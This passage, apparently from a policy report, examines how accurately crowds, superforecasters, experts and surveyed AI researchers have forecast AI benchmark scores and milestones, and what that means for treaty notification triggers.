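The difference between benchmarks and each of the other groups was statistically significant, though the evidence was weakest for economic indicators. Some of the other measures are weak evidence of AI capabilities. Prieto notes that the supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking mostly run numerical simulations, and that paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The largest errors in the computing forecasts came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he attributes to pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The benchmark result matters most to a government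 that wants warning about capabilities, and the crowd's benchmark forecasts were too low.

### Accuracy, crowd size and horizon

The tournament forecasts were also less accurate than usual for the site. Prieto used a log score, which is higher when a forecast placed more probability close to the actual result. A flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly over the allowed range, scores zero, and this is what Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* means by "chance". The tournament average was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. Depending on the base of the logarithm, the crowd in the tournament typically put about 1.6 to 2 times as much probability near the result as a flat forecast would, compared with about 4.5 to 9 times site-wide.

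About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat distribution. Even a perfect forecast would sometimes lose to a flat one. For the total of two dice, it would win only two times in three, because unlikely totals such as 2 and 12 sometimes come up. A Metaculus researcher pointed out that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site and makes the comparison with 2.17 somewhat unfair. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

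He found no relationship between accuracy and the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100 per question. A crowd of 25 may already get most of the benefit of averaging, so a government could not expect to remove the bias on benchmarks by recruiting more forecasters of the same kind.

He also did not find that forecasts were less accurate when the result was further away, but his estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. It ranges from −0.002 to +0.002 per unit of time, and the unit is almost certainly a day, given how much the scores vary. Over a year, the log score could therefore rise or fall by about 0.7, as much as the tournament average. If a treaty froze its forecasts two years ahead, this result would not show that they were as good as forecasts made six months ahead.

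The choice of forecasters may matter more than their number. The participants in an earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, were a mix of the site's best forecasters and AI safety experts. Their average score on numerical questions was 1.766, much better than the tournament's 0.701, and Prieto found no evidence of bias. But only 11 numerical questions had resolved, and those may have been easier than the tournament's.

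### Choosing what to forecast

These results imply that raising every AI forecast to fix the error on benchmarks would make the forecasts for hardware and paper counts even worse. A notification rule would therefore need a separate record of past errors for each kind of indicator.

Even "computing power" is too broad a category, because forecasters can err in opposite directions within it. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes a later set of forecasts of global progress measures, made by the public and a group of its most accurate forecasters. A forum user's informal check, made with language models, suggests that forecasters expected the fastest supercomputer of 2025 to be more than twice as fast as it was, but underestimated the computing power used in the largest AI training run. The public's median was about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, while the largest known run used an estimated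 total of around 5 × 10²⁶, more than seven times as many. A treaty that relied on the tournament's record for hardware would adjust its forecast of training runs in the wrong direction.

### Evidence since 2023

Prieto did the analysis himself without thorough outside review, and 42 of the questions, many of them long-range, had not resolved. Most of the forecasts came due before or very soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of how well the crowd has done since AI has been constantly in the news. When discussing the study, he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but he expected forecasters had already become more optimistic in response.

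Forecasts for 2025 suggest he may have been right, although they come from a different group. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey run by the website AI Digest was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public concern about AI. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had thought the opposite mistake was more common.

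No one appears to have repeated the even-spread test on Metaculus's AI questions with results from 2025 or 2026. The site's recent evaluations mostly measure how well AI systems forecast. Metaculus scored its spring 2026 tournament on 297 questions, on topics from elections to cryptocurrencies, and compared AI systems with professional forecasters on 99 of them, but it did not report whether forecasts of AI progress were too high or too low. Anyone correcting a Metaculus forecast for bias today would therefore have to use errors from 2023 or earlier. If the crowd has since learned from those errors, the correction would make the baseline too high, and some unexpected gains would go unnoticed.

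## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts

Prieto found some evidence that accuracy depends more on who makes a forecast than on how many people contribute, but he could not compare his groups directly because they had answered different questions. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject specialists forecast the same AI results over the same months, which allows a direct comparison. Both groups expected too little progress. The superforecasters, whose records would make them a natural choice for an official baseline, expected even less than the specialists.

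### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other published accounts give the reverse. The 172 questions ranged from outcomes due within two or three years to the risk of global catastrophe by 2100.

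Participants competed in teams for money over four stages. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, the hope was that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead both groups to good answers. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

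The two groups did not converge on most of the long-run risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. Negotiators who asked rival groups of forecasters to talk until they agreed on a baseline might therefore end up with two different baselines.

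Rewarding forecasters for accuracy works only when the outcomes are known within a reasonable time. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because forecasters wait so long to learn whether they were right. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, is one remedy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested it by randomly assigning people to different scoring methods. People who predicted each other's forecasts were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group that felt accountable to neither standard.

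Governments could use reciprocal scoring to pay for forecasts of dangerous abilities whose test results may never become public. But this method rewards forecasters for matching their peers, so it gives them no reason to correct a mistake they all share.

### What they expected of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute published its scoring that September. Three of the AI questions were about scores on the language benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (multiple-choice questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

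The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
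| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute does not explain in its summary how it calculated these probabilities. A forecast spread over many possible scores gives almost no probability to any exact score, so the figures must refer to a range, presumably all scores at least as high as the actual result. If so, a trigger at the 95th percentile would have fired only for the Olympiad under the superforecasters' forecasts, and never under the experts'. A trigger at the 90th percentile would have fired for three of the four results under the superforecasters' forecasts and for one under the experts'.

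Combining the forecasts differently could change this count. In the tournament's final stage, the experts' combined 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 95%. Metaculus resolved its own question about the best MATH score by 1 January 2025 at 94.8%. If the tournament used a similar figure, the chance of a score at least that high was only a little over 5% under the experts' combined distribution, not 21.4%.

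Both numbers can be right if the institute averaged the individual experts' probabilities. Suppose three of five experts gave such a score a 5% chance and the other two gave it 45%. The median would be 5%, but the average would be 21%. The tournament's rules may also have led to a lower official score than Metaculus's. In either case, if a treaty named "the experts' forecast" without specifying a formula, its parties could dispute whether a result like this one required a notice.

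### How strong the evidence is

Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster gives an average probability of 50% to at least as much progress as actually occurred, because the outcomes fall evenly across the forecaster's percentiles. The superforecasters gave an average of 9.7%.

The superforecasters' four probabilities add up to 0.389. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get a total that low with probability 0.389⁴/24, or about 0.1%. The same calculation gives about 4% for the experts, whose probabilities add up to 0.985.

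But the questions were not independent. Three of them measured language models, and two involved competition mathematics. If all four results had always risen and fallen together, they would count as a single question, and the chances would be about 10% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The true figures lie between these and the ones that assume independence. The evidence of underprediction is therefore fairly strong for the superforecasters and much weaker for the experts.

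The Olympiad question also makes the forecasters look worse than they should, because it asked for the year of the first gold medal. If no system had won one by mid-2025, the question would still have been open and the institute could not have scored it. The "when" questions in Metaculus's early record had the same problem. Without the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' average rises to 12.2% and the experts' to 30%. If the three remaining questions are independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have averages that low about 0.8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The superforecasters' forecasts still look too low, but the experts' low average could easily be bad luck.

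### MATH forecasts before and after Minerva

Participants submitted their first-stage forecasts around July 2022, just as Google published Minerva's MATH result. In these forecasts, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than 5 points above the score Minerva had already reached.

Most of the superforecasters had probably not heard about Minerva, or had run out of time to take it into account. The AI experts did not make the same mistake, perhaps only because they learned of the result before their forecasts were due. By the final stage, around October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably. At least one participant cited the Hypermind crowd's forecast on MATH, which had been too low, as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

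If a treaty had frozen the first-stage forecast, its trigger would have been a score of 55%. The record reached 69.6% by June 2023, so a government would have had to send a notice about the 2024 forecast before 2024 began. Freezing the forecast three months later would have raised the trigger a great deal, although much of the relevant news was already public in July. The organizers of an official forecast could reduce this problem by showing every forecaster the latest record on the day the forecast closes, but Hypermind's chart of current scores may have pulled some guesses down.

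Even the final forecasts soon looked low. In August 2023 Steinhardt compared them with Metaculus's forecasts for 2024, which drew on almost a year of extra news. The Metaculus medians were higher than those of both groups on both benchmarks. He then calculated the probability, according to Metaculus's forecasts, that the 2024 scores would exceed each group's 95th percentile, which should happen 5% of the time.

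| Benchmark | Chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

The experts did better in this comparison because their medians were higher, even though their distributions were narrower above the median. But their distributions were probably still too narrow. Their median for MATH was 80%, almost the same as the 80.7% that Steinhardt had forecast in July 2022. Their 95th percentile was 95%, while his was 97.5%. Metaculus gave the score a 15% chance of exceeding their 95th percentile and a 7% chance of exceeding his. The 2.5 extra points therefore roughly halved the expected rate of false alarms, a difference that negotiators would have missed if they had compared only the medians.

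### Crowds against trend lines

The tournament suggests that a government should use the median of many forecasts as its baseline, rather than the forecast of its best individual forecaster. Across all 38 questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts. If participants' scores followed a bell curve, that improvement would move a typical forecaster from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

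Taking the median partly cancels out the mistakes that differ between forecasters, but not the mistakes they share. For example, if each forecaster's error on a benchmark is the sum of a shared part of 10 points and an individual part with a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error of one forecaster is √(10² + 20²), or about 22 points. For the average of 30 forecasters whose individual errors are independent, it is √(10² + 20²/30), or about 11 points, and adding more forecasters never brings it below 10. A median behaves in much the same way. In 2022, forecasters seem to have shared the mistake of expecting too little of AI, so taking the median would have made the baseline steadier but not much higher.

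The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters, including superforecasters and experts, failed to beat either. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. According to the institute, the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly and kept to their trends.

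A trend line is attractive as a baseline for notification because both parties to a treaty could calculate it themselves, without recruiting forecasters or worrying about who had influenced them. But the institute's comparison covers all subjects together, and a trend line can perform badly on an AI benchmark such as MATH. On the day before Minerva's release, the record had hardly moved from about 7%, so extending the trend would have predicted roughly 7% for 2024. Once Minerva was out, the trend was about 2.9 points a month, and the same method would have predicted a score above 100% before the end of 2023. The parties could choose a curve that levels off as it nears 100%, but they would have to agree on the curve and on how many past scores to fit it to, and either choice could decide whether a notice was due.

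A trend line also gives only a single number, so to set a trigger at the 95th percentile, the parties would need to know how far past results fell from earlier trend lines. A new benchmark has hardly any past results, but forecasters can at least use their experience with other benchmarks.

### Climate technology

Both groups expected too much progress on the tournament's climate questions, which suggests that the low AI forecasts did not come from a general tendency to doubt that technology will advance quickly. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. A correction designed for AI benchmarks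 would make these errors worse, as it would for Metaculus's hardware forecasts.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect either knowledge that the superforecasters lacked or a tendency among specialists to expect a lot of progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI. The tournament results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

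### Few specialists and distant dates

Few of the experts were AI specialists, and not all of them answered every AI question. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The experts' figure came from five people, and if it is their median, it is one person's answer. The median date for the arrival of advanced AI was 2046 among the nine AI specialists who gave one and 2060 among more than 30 superforecasters. A notification rule based on a panel this small could give a different result from one year to the next because one person left.

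The AGI question has another weakness as a model for a treaty, because one man's opinion decides how it resolves. Under such a treaty, a government's duty to warn others would depend on whether he changed his mind.

Participants forecast the inputs to AI systems as well as their capabilities, and both groups' input forecasts look too low. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with estimates from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch put the cost of the most expensive AI training run at $60 million in 2023. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million.

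The gap widens with time. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2030, and the experts' implied 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Over six years, spending would grow 1.9-fold at the top of the superforecasters' range, 2.9-fold at the top of the experts' range and 5.8-fold at the bottom of Epoch's. Forecasts that look only somewhat cautious as yearly growth rates can therefore be very far apart by the time a treaty compares them with reality.

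Discussion seems to have made the experts' spending forecasts less accurate. The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters, then lowered them, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. Those arguing for low figures said that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that growth could not last, and that cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the larger size of new models. They also expected a shortage of data to hold language models back. Each of these arguments was reasonable in 2022, but together they moved the better-informed group further from Epoch's estimates. A panel that wants to preserve what its specialists know might do better to collect their forecasts before the discussion starts and keep them on record beside the final ones.

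The 2025 scoring is also of limited use to a government because the forecasts had long horizons. Benchmark forecasts made in October 2022 for 2024, and an Olympiad forecast that came due in 2025, show how far off forecasts can be over two or three years, but not how large the errors would be on the one-year forecasts that a notification rule would more likely use. Participants who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

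## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers have hundreds or thousands of respondents, whereas the 2022 tournament had so few AI specialists that one person could move their median forecast. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the longest series, with surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Respondents estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and when machines will do everything better than people. A government could use those dates as its standard and send a notice whenever AI reached a milestone much earlier than the researchers had expected.

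### Who answers

The surveys' organisers contact researchers who recently published at leading machine-learning venues. In 2016 they contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023 they contacted around 20,000 authors from five conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. The figures for the latest survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

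| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of machines beating people at all tasks | 50% chance that machines could do all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022). Of the 2,652 researchers invited, 524 took part. In aggregate, they gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. But Zhang and colleagues had reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, so their results are hard to compare with the rest of the series.

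Because so many people decline, those who reply may hold unusual views. To limit this, the organisers pay respondents, send many reminders and keep the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The organisers also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected human-level AI sooner. If everyone had replied, the forecast date would therefore probably have been somewhat earlier.

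The December 2024 sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI, because those companies now publish less at these venues. After the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

### One curve from three answers

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Half estimate how many years will pass before the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the probability that it will be feasible by each of three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

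The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, which is often used to model waiting times, to each person's three points. It gives a wait of t years a density proportional to t^(k−1)·e^(−t/θ), where k sets the curve's shape and θ stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, the analysts choose the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the curve's.

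In 2023 the median answers to the fixed-probability question about all tasks were 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits these answers well, reaching the same probabilities after 4.9, 20 and 53 years. But a curve with two parameters cannot match every set of three points.

Finally, the analysts average the curves by taking, for each future year, the mean of all respondents' probabilities that the milestone will be feasible by then. The published date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

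### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Forecasts for all tasks or all jobs cannot yet be checked, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a person. In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities judged which of these AI had publicly reached. The survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, so he compared 6.5 years of achievements with the forecasts for 5.5 years. Levermore (2023) estimated that respondents had expected AI to reach about nine milestones, and judged that it had reached ten.

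He gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times longer (0.26 in his summary, 0.27 in his main text) or 1.5 times shorter (0.29). Smaller shifts, by a factor of 1.2, also made it worse, so the respondents had judged the overall pace about right.

A score of 0.21 is weaker evidence that the researchers knew which milestones would come first. Someone who expected nine of the 32 to be met, with no idea which, would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31, because confident forecasts are penalised heavily when they are wrong. The researchers knew enough about which tasks were nearer to offset that penalty, but scored only slightly better than if they had given every milestone a 28% chance. Levermore's method also rounded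 their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which he thinks penalised them unfairly.

The score also depends on a few disputed judgements. After readers objected, Levermore changed his verdicts on two milestones, beating the best players at the video game StarCraft and explaining game play, which made the score slightly worse. If he had also counted writing a good high-school essay as met, which Microsoft's Bing chatbot could arguably do soon afterwards, the score would have been 0.24. Each milestone makes up 1/32 of the score, so changing one with a forecast probability of 10% from "not met" to "met" adds (0.9² − 0.1²)/32, or 0.025.

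The overall score also doesn't show that the errors went in opposite directions. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in robotics and games. Levermore's table lists 13 milestones that the researchers gave a 10% chance of happening within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10, which implies roughly 14% within 5.5 years. About two of the 13 should have happened by then, and four did. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated group would see four or more about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. But all four involved language, speech or images: answering open-ended questions, transcribing speech, explaining game play, and generating video from a photograph. The other nine included running a 5-kilometre race and assembling LEGO.

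The 2022 answers look less accurate. In the discussion of Levermore's scoring, one reader noted that respondents had put several milestones about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. At least one other milestone had clearly been met before the survey began. The reader suspected that the 2016 group had done well by luck. The survey method may explain part of the error. Grace and colleagues kept old tasks on the list whether or not they thought AI could already do them, and a gamma curve starts at the survey date, so it gives even a finished task a future date.

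No later scoring appears to have been published, although the first ten years ended in 2026. Anyone scoring the forecasts would need to settle what the researchers predicted, because the existing counts differ. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 20 of the 32 milestones an even chance within ten years. Levermore's table gives 28, because he used only the median answers to the fixed-probability questions, and many of those were exactly ten years.

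### How far the dates have moved

The date by which surveyed AI researchers expected machines to beat people at all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier by December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in December 2024.

The larger sample does not seem to explain the jump in 2023. The organisers added four venues that year, but respondents from the original two held very similar views to the rest. Much had happened between the surveys, including the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A change this large could be a reasonable response to news, but it means that whether a notice is due could depend on which year's survey is used. In 2022 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines beating people at all tasks by 2029, and in 2023 it gave a 10% chance by 2027. Suppose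 a treaty required notice of anything with a forecast probability below 10%, and such machines arrived in 2028. A notice would be due under the 2022 forecast but not under the 2023 one.

All three revisions since 2016 were towards earlier dates. An ideal forecaster's revisions should have no predictable direction, since anyone who expects to revise a date earlier should do so at once. Three moves towards earlier dates in a row would still happen by chance about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the researchers react too slowly. Zhang and colleagues re-asked a small panel from the 2016 survey, and its date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant.

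Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern in older predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The surveys do not fit this pattern well. The forecast wait was 45 years in 2016 and 38 in 2022, and it has been within the 15-to-25-year range only since 2023. Later surveys will show whether it stays there.

The shorter-term forecasts moved less consistently. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and 15 of them had later dates in 2023. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved 14 years earlier.

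### How the wording changes the answer

AI researchers forecast dates decades later when asked about jobs instead of tasks. The task definition requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the job definition requires the same for every occupation. The jobs date was about 70 years later in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the latest one. It should not be later, because jobs are made of tasks, and machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job.

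Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for all tasks and all jobs differ. The order of the questions may be one reason. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go, which may have reminded them of difficult cases. The dates by which respondents saw a 10% chance also differ, at 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all jobs. Respondents therefore gave machines that could do everything by 2030 less than a 10% chance on the jobs question, but more than a 10% chance on the tasks question.

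People tend to cite whichever date is better known. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) looked at 20 academic works citing the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and the seventh also gave the date for jobs.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are given fixed dates or fixed probabilities. In 2023 the combined forecast for all tasks reached 50% after 17 years among respondents given fixed probabilities, and after 34 years among those given fixed dates. In the raw answers, the median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50% said 20 years, while the median respondent in the other group, asked for the chance within 20 years, said 30%.

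The published date combines answers from both groups, so no respondent was asked the question it seems to answer. Negotiators could fix one wording in advance, but they would have no record of which wording gives more accurate forecasts, and each side could favour the one that suited its interests.

### How the calculation changes the answer

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the analysts' choices affected the results. Some of the curves they had fitted to individual answers matched those answers very poorly. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve put the chance at 99.98%. When Adamczewski instead used curves that passed exactly through each respondent's three points, the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

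How the analysts combine the curves matters much more. They cannot average the years, because a few people give enormous numbers. For a 50% chance that machines could do all jobs, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. Instead, they can average the probabilities for each year, as Grace and colleagues did, or take the median.

The mean can be far above the median when a minority gives high probabilities. In the survey answers about all jobs, a large majority gave very low probabilities for 2040 and a minority gave high ones. The same effect may also explain the tournament experts' two different figures for MATH.

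| Method applied to the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Jobs only, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and jobs together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The second row is Adamczewski's calculation with the original method, and differs slightly from the published 2116. He prefers the third row, but has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose the median for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether analysts take it across years or across probabilities. He is more confident that the results should show how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of them gave full automation by 2048 between a 1% and a 60% chance.

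The published graphs also show a 95% confidence interval, which is a poor guide to that disagreement. The interval reflects how precisely the survey measured the average view, so it shrank in 2023 because more people answered, although their opinions had not converged. If treaty drafters mistook it for the forecast's own uncertainty, they would set a trigger that was met far too easily.

### What a trigger could use

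Surveys are best suited to broad milestones that take years to reach. A rule could require notice when AI does something that the latest survey gave less than a 10% chance of being feasible by then. In 2016, for example, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of winning the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, by 2031. Any earlier win would require notice. The Olympiad result of July 2025 suggests that 2031 was too late, although the contests differ. Even in 2023, respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

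Under such a rule, someone would have to decide when a milestone had been met. The survey defines a milestone as feasible when a laboratory could meet it within a year if it chose to, which outsiders can rarely observe. Levermore therefore had to count public achievements, and his 90% interval for the number of milestones met still ran from 7 to 15. A treaty would have to replace "feasible" with a public demonstration under agreed conditions, and the researchers would have to forecast that demonstration.

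The surveys are also slow to appear. The December 2024 answers came out in September 2026, so they were 21 months old by the time a government could use them as a baseline. Respondents also have little reason to think hard about each answer. The organisers pay them for taking part, and the questionnaire takes about 15 minutes. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

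The surveys seldom provide forecasts for a specific benchmark on a specific date. Respondents are asked when AI will reach a given achievement, but a trigger based on scores needs a range of likely scores for a given year. The organisers could get that range by asking when the record would pass 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, then calculating the probability of each score on the chosen date. But each respondent in 2023 answered for only four tasks, and each task received about 250 estimates. At that rate, five thresholds on each of ten benchmarks would need 12,500 estimates from 3,125 people, more than replied to any of the surveys. The organisers would also have to repeat the exercise whenever a benchmark became too easy to be useful.

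## Repeated panels and yearly surveys since 2025

Since 2025, two projects have collected forecasts of particular scores on particular dates, which the surveys of AI researchers leave out. The website AI Digest invites anyone to predict how far AI will advance by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, questions a standing panel of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. Many of these forecasts are for a year ahead or less, and the dates for several have already passed.

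### One year of forecasts from AI Digest

AI Digest recruited 421 people for its survey on 2025, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. The respondents chose to take part and were not a cross-section of AI researchers. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes them as fairly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half thought machines would beat people at all tasks by 2030, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave that a 50% chance by 2042. Three quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

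Respondents forecast the best score on five benchmarks related to AI research.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | professional computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
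| OSWorld | simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, created RE-Bench. A score of 0 matches the starting code METR supplies, and a score of 1 matches human experts, so a system that outperforms the experts scores above 1.

These forecasts were much better than Hypermind's in 2022, when the crowd missed the MATH score by 38 points after ten months. The largest miss here was 20 points after a year, and the FrontierMath median was within a point of the result. Four of the five results came in above the median. This is weak evidence of underprediction, since a calibrated crowd would have at least four results above its median about 19% of the time if the questions were independent.

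Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, then corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error to nearly 13 points. The RE-Bench result may also be too low. It is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and two newer, untested models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, might have scored higher.

The median forecast was furthest off on Cybench, where a few dozen respondents had explained their forecasts in writing. Epoch AI suspects that some mistakenly relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard instead of extending its past trend, and that others mistakenly expected companies not to publish high computer security scores because they would bring scrutiny. The second group was partly forecasting what companies would publish, not what their systems could do. A notification rule would have to distinguish between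 the two, since a low forecast looks accurate if a company hides a high score.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which respondents overestimated progress. Some forecast scores near 90%, noting that companies tune their models for it and that scores tend to rise quickly to a ceiling once they start to climb. Epoch AI agreed with most of this reasoning and found the shortfall slightly puzzling.

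The starting scores were partly out of date. Several weeks after the survey opened, the organisers added newer figures because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and on FrontierMath to 24%. Some respondents therefore reasoned from a SWE-bench Verified score of 55% and others from 71.7%. The median forecast of 88% implies a gain of 33 points from the older score but only 16 from the newer one, so the choice of starting score would matter to any rule that compares gains.

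### Revenue

Respondents' revenue forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year) was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

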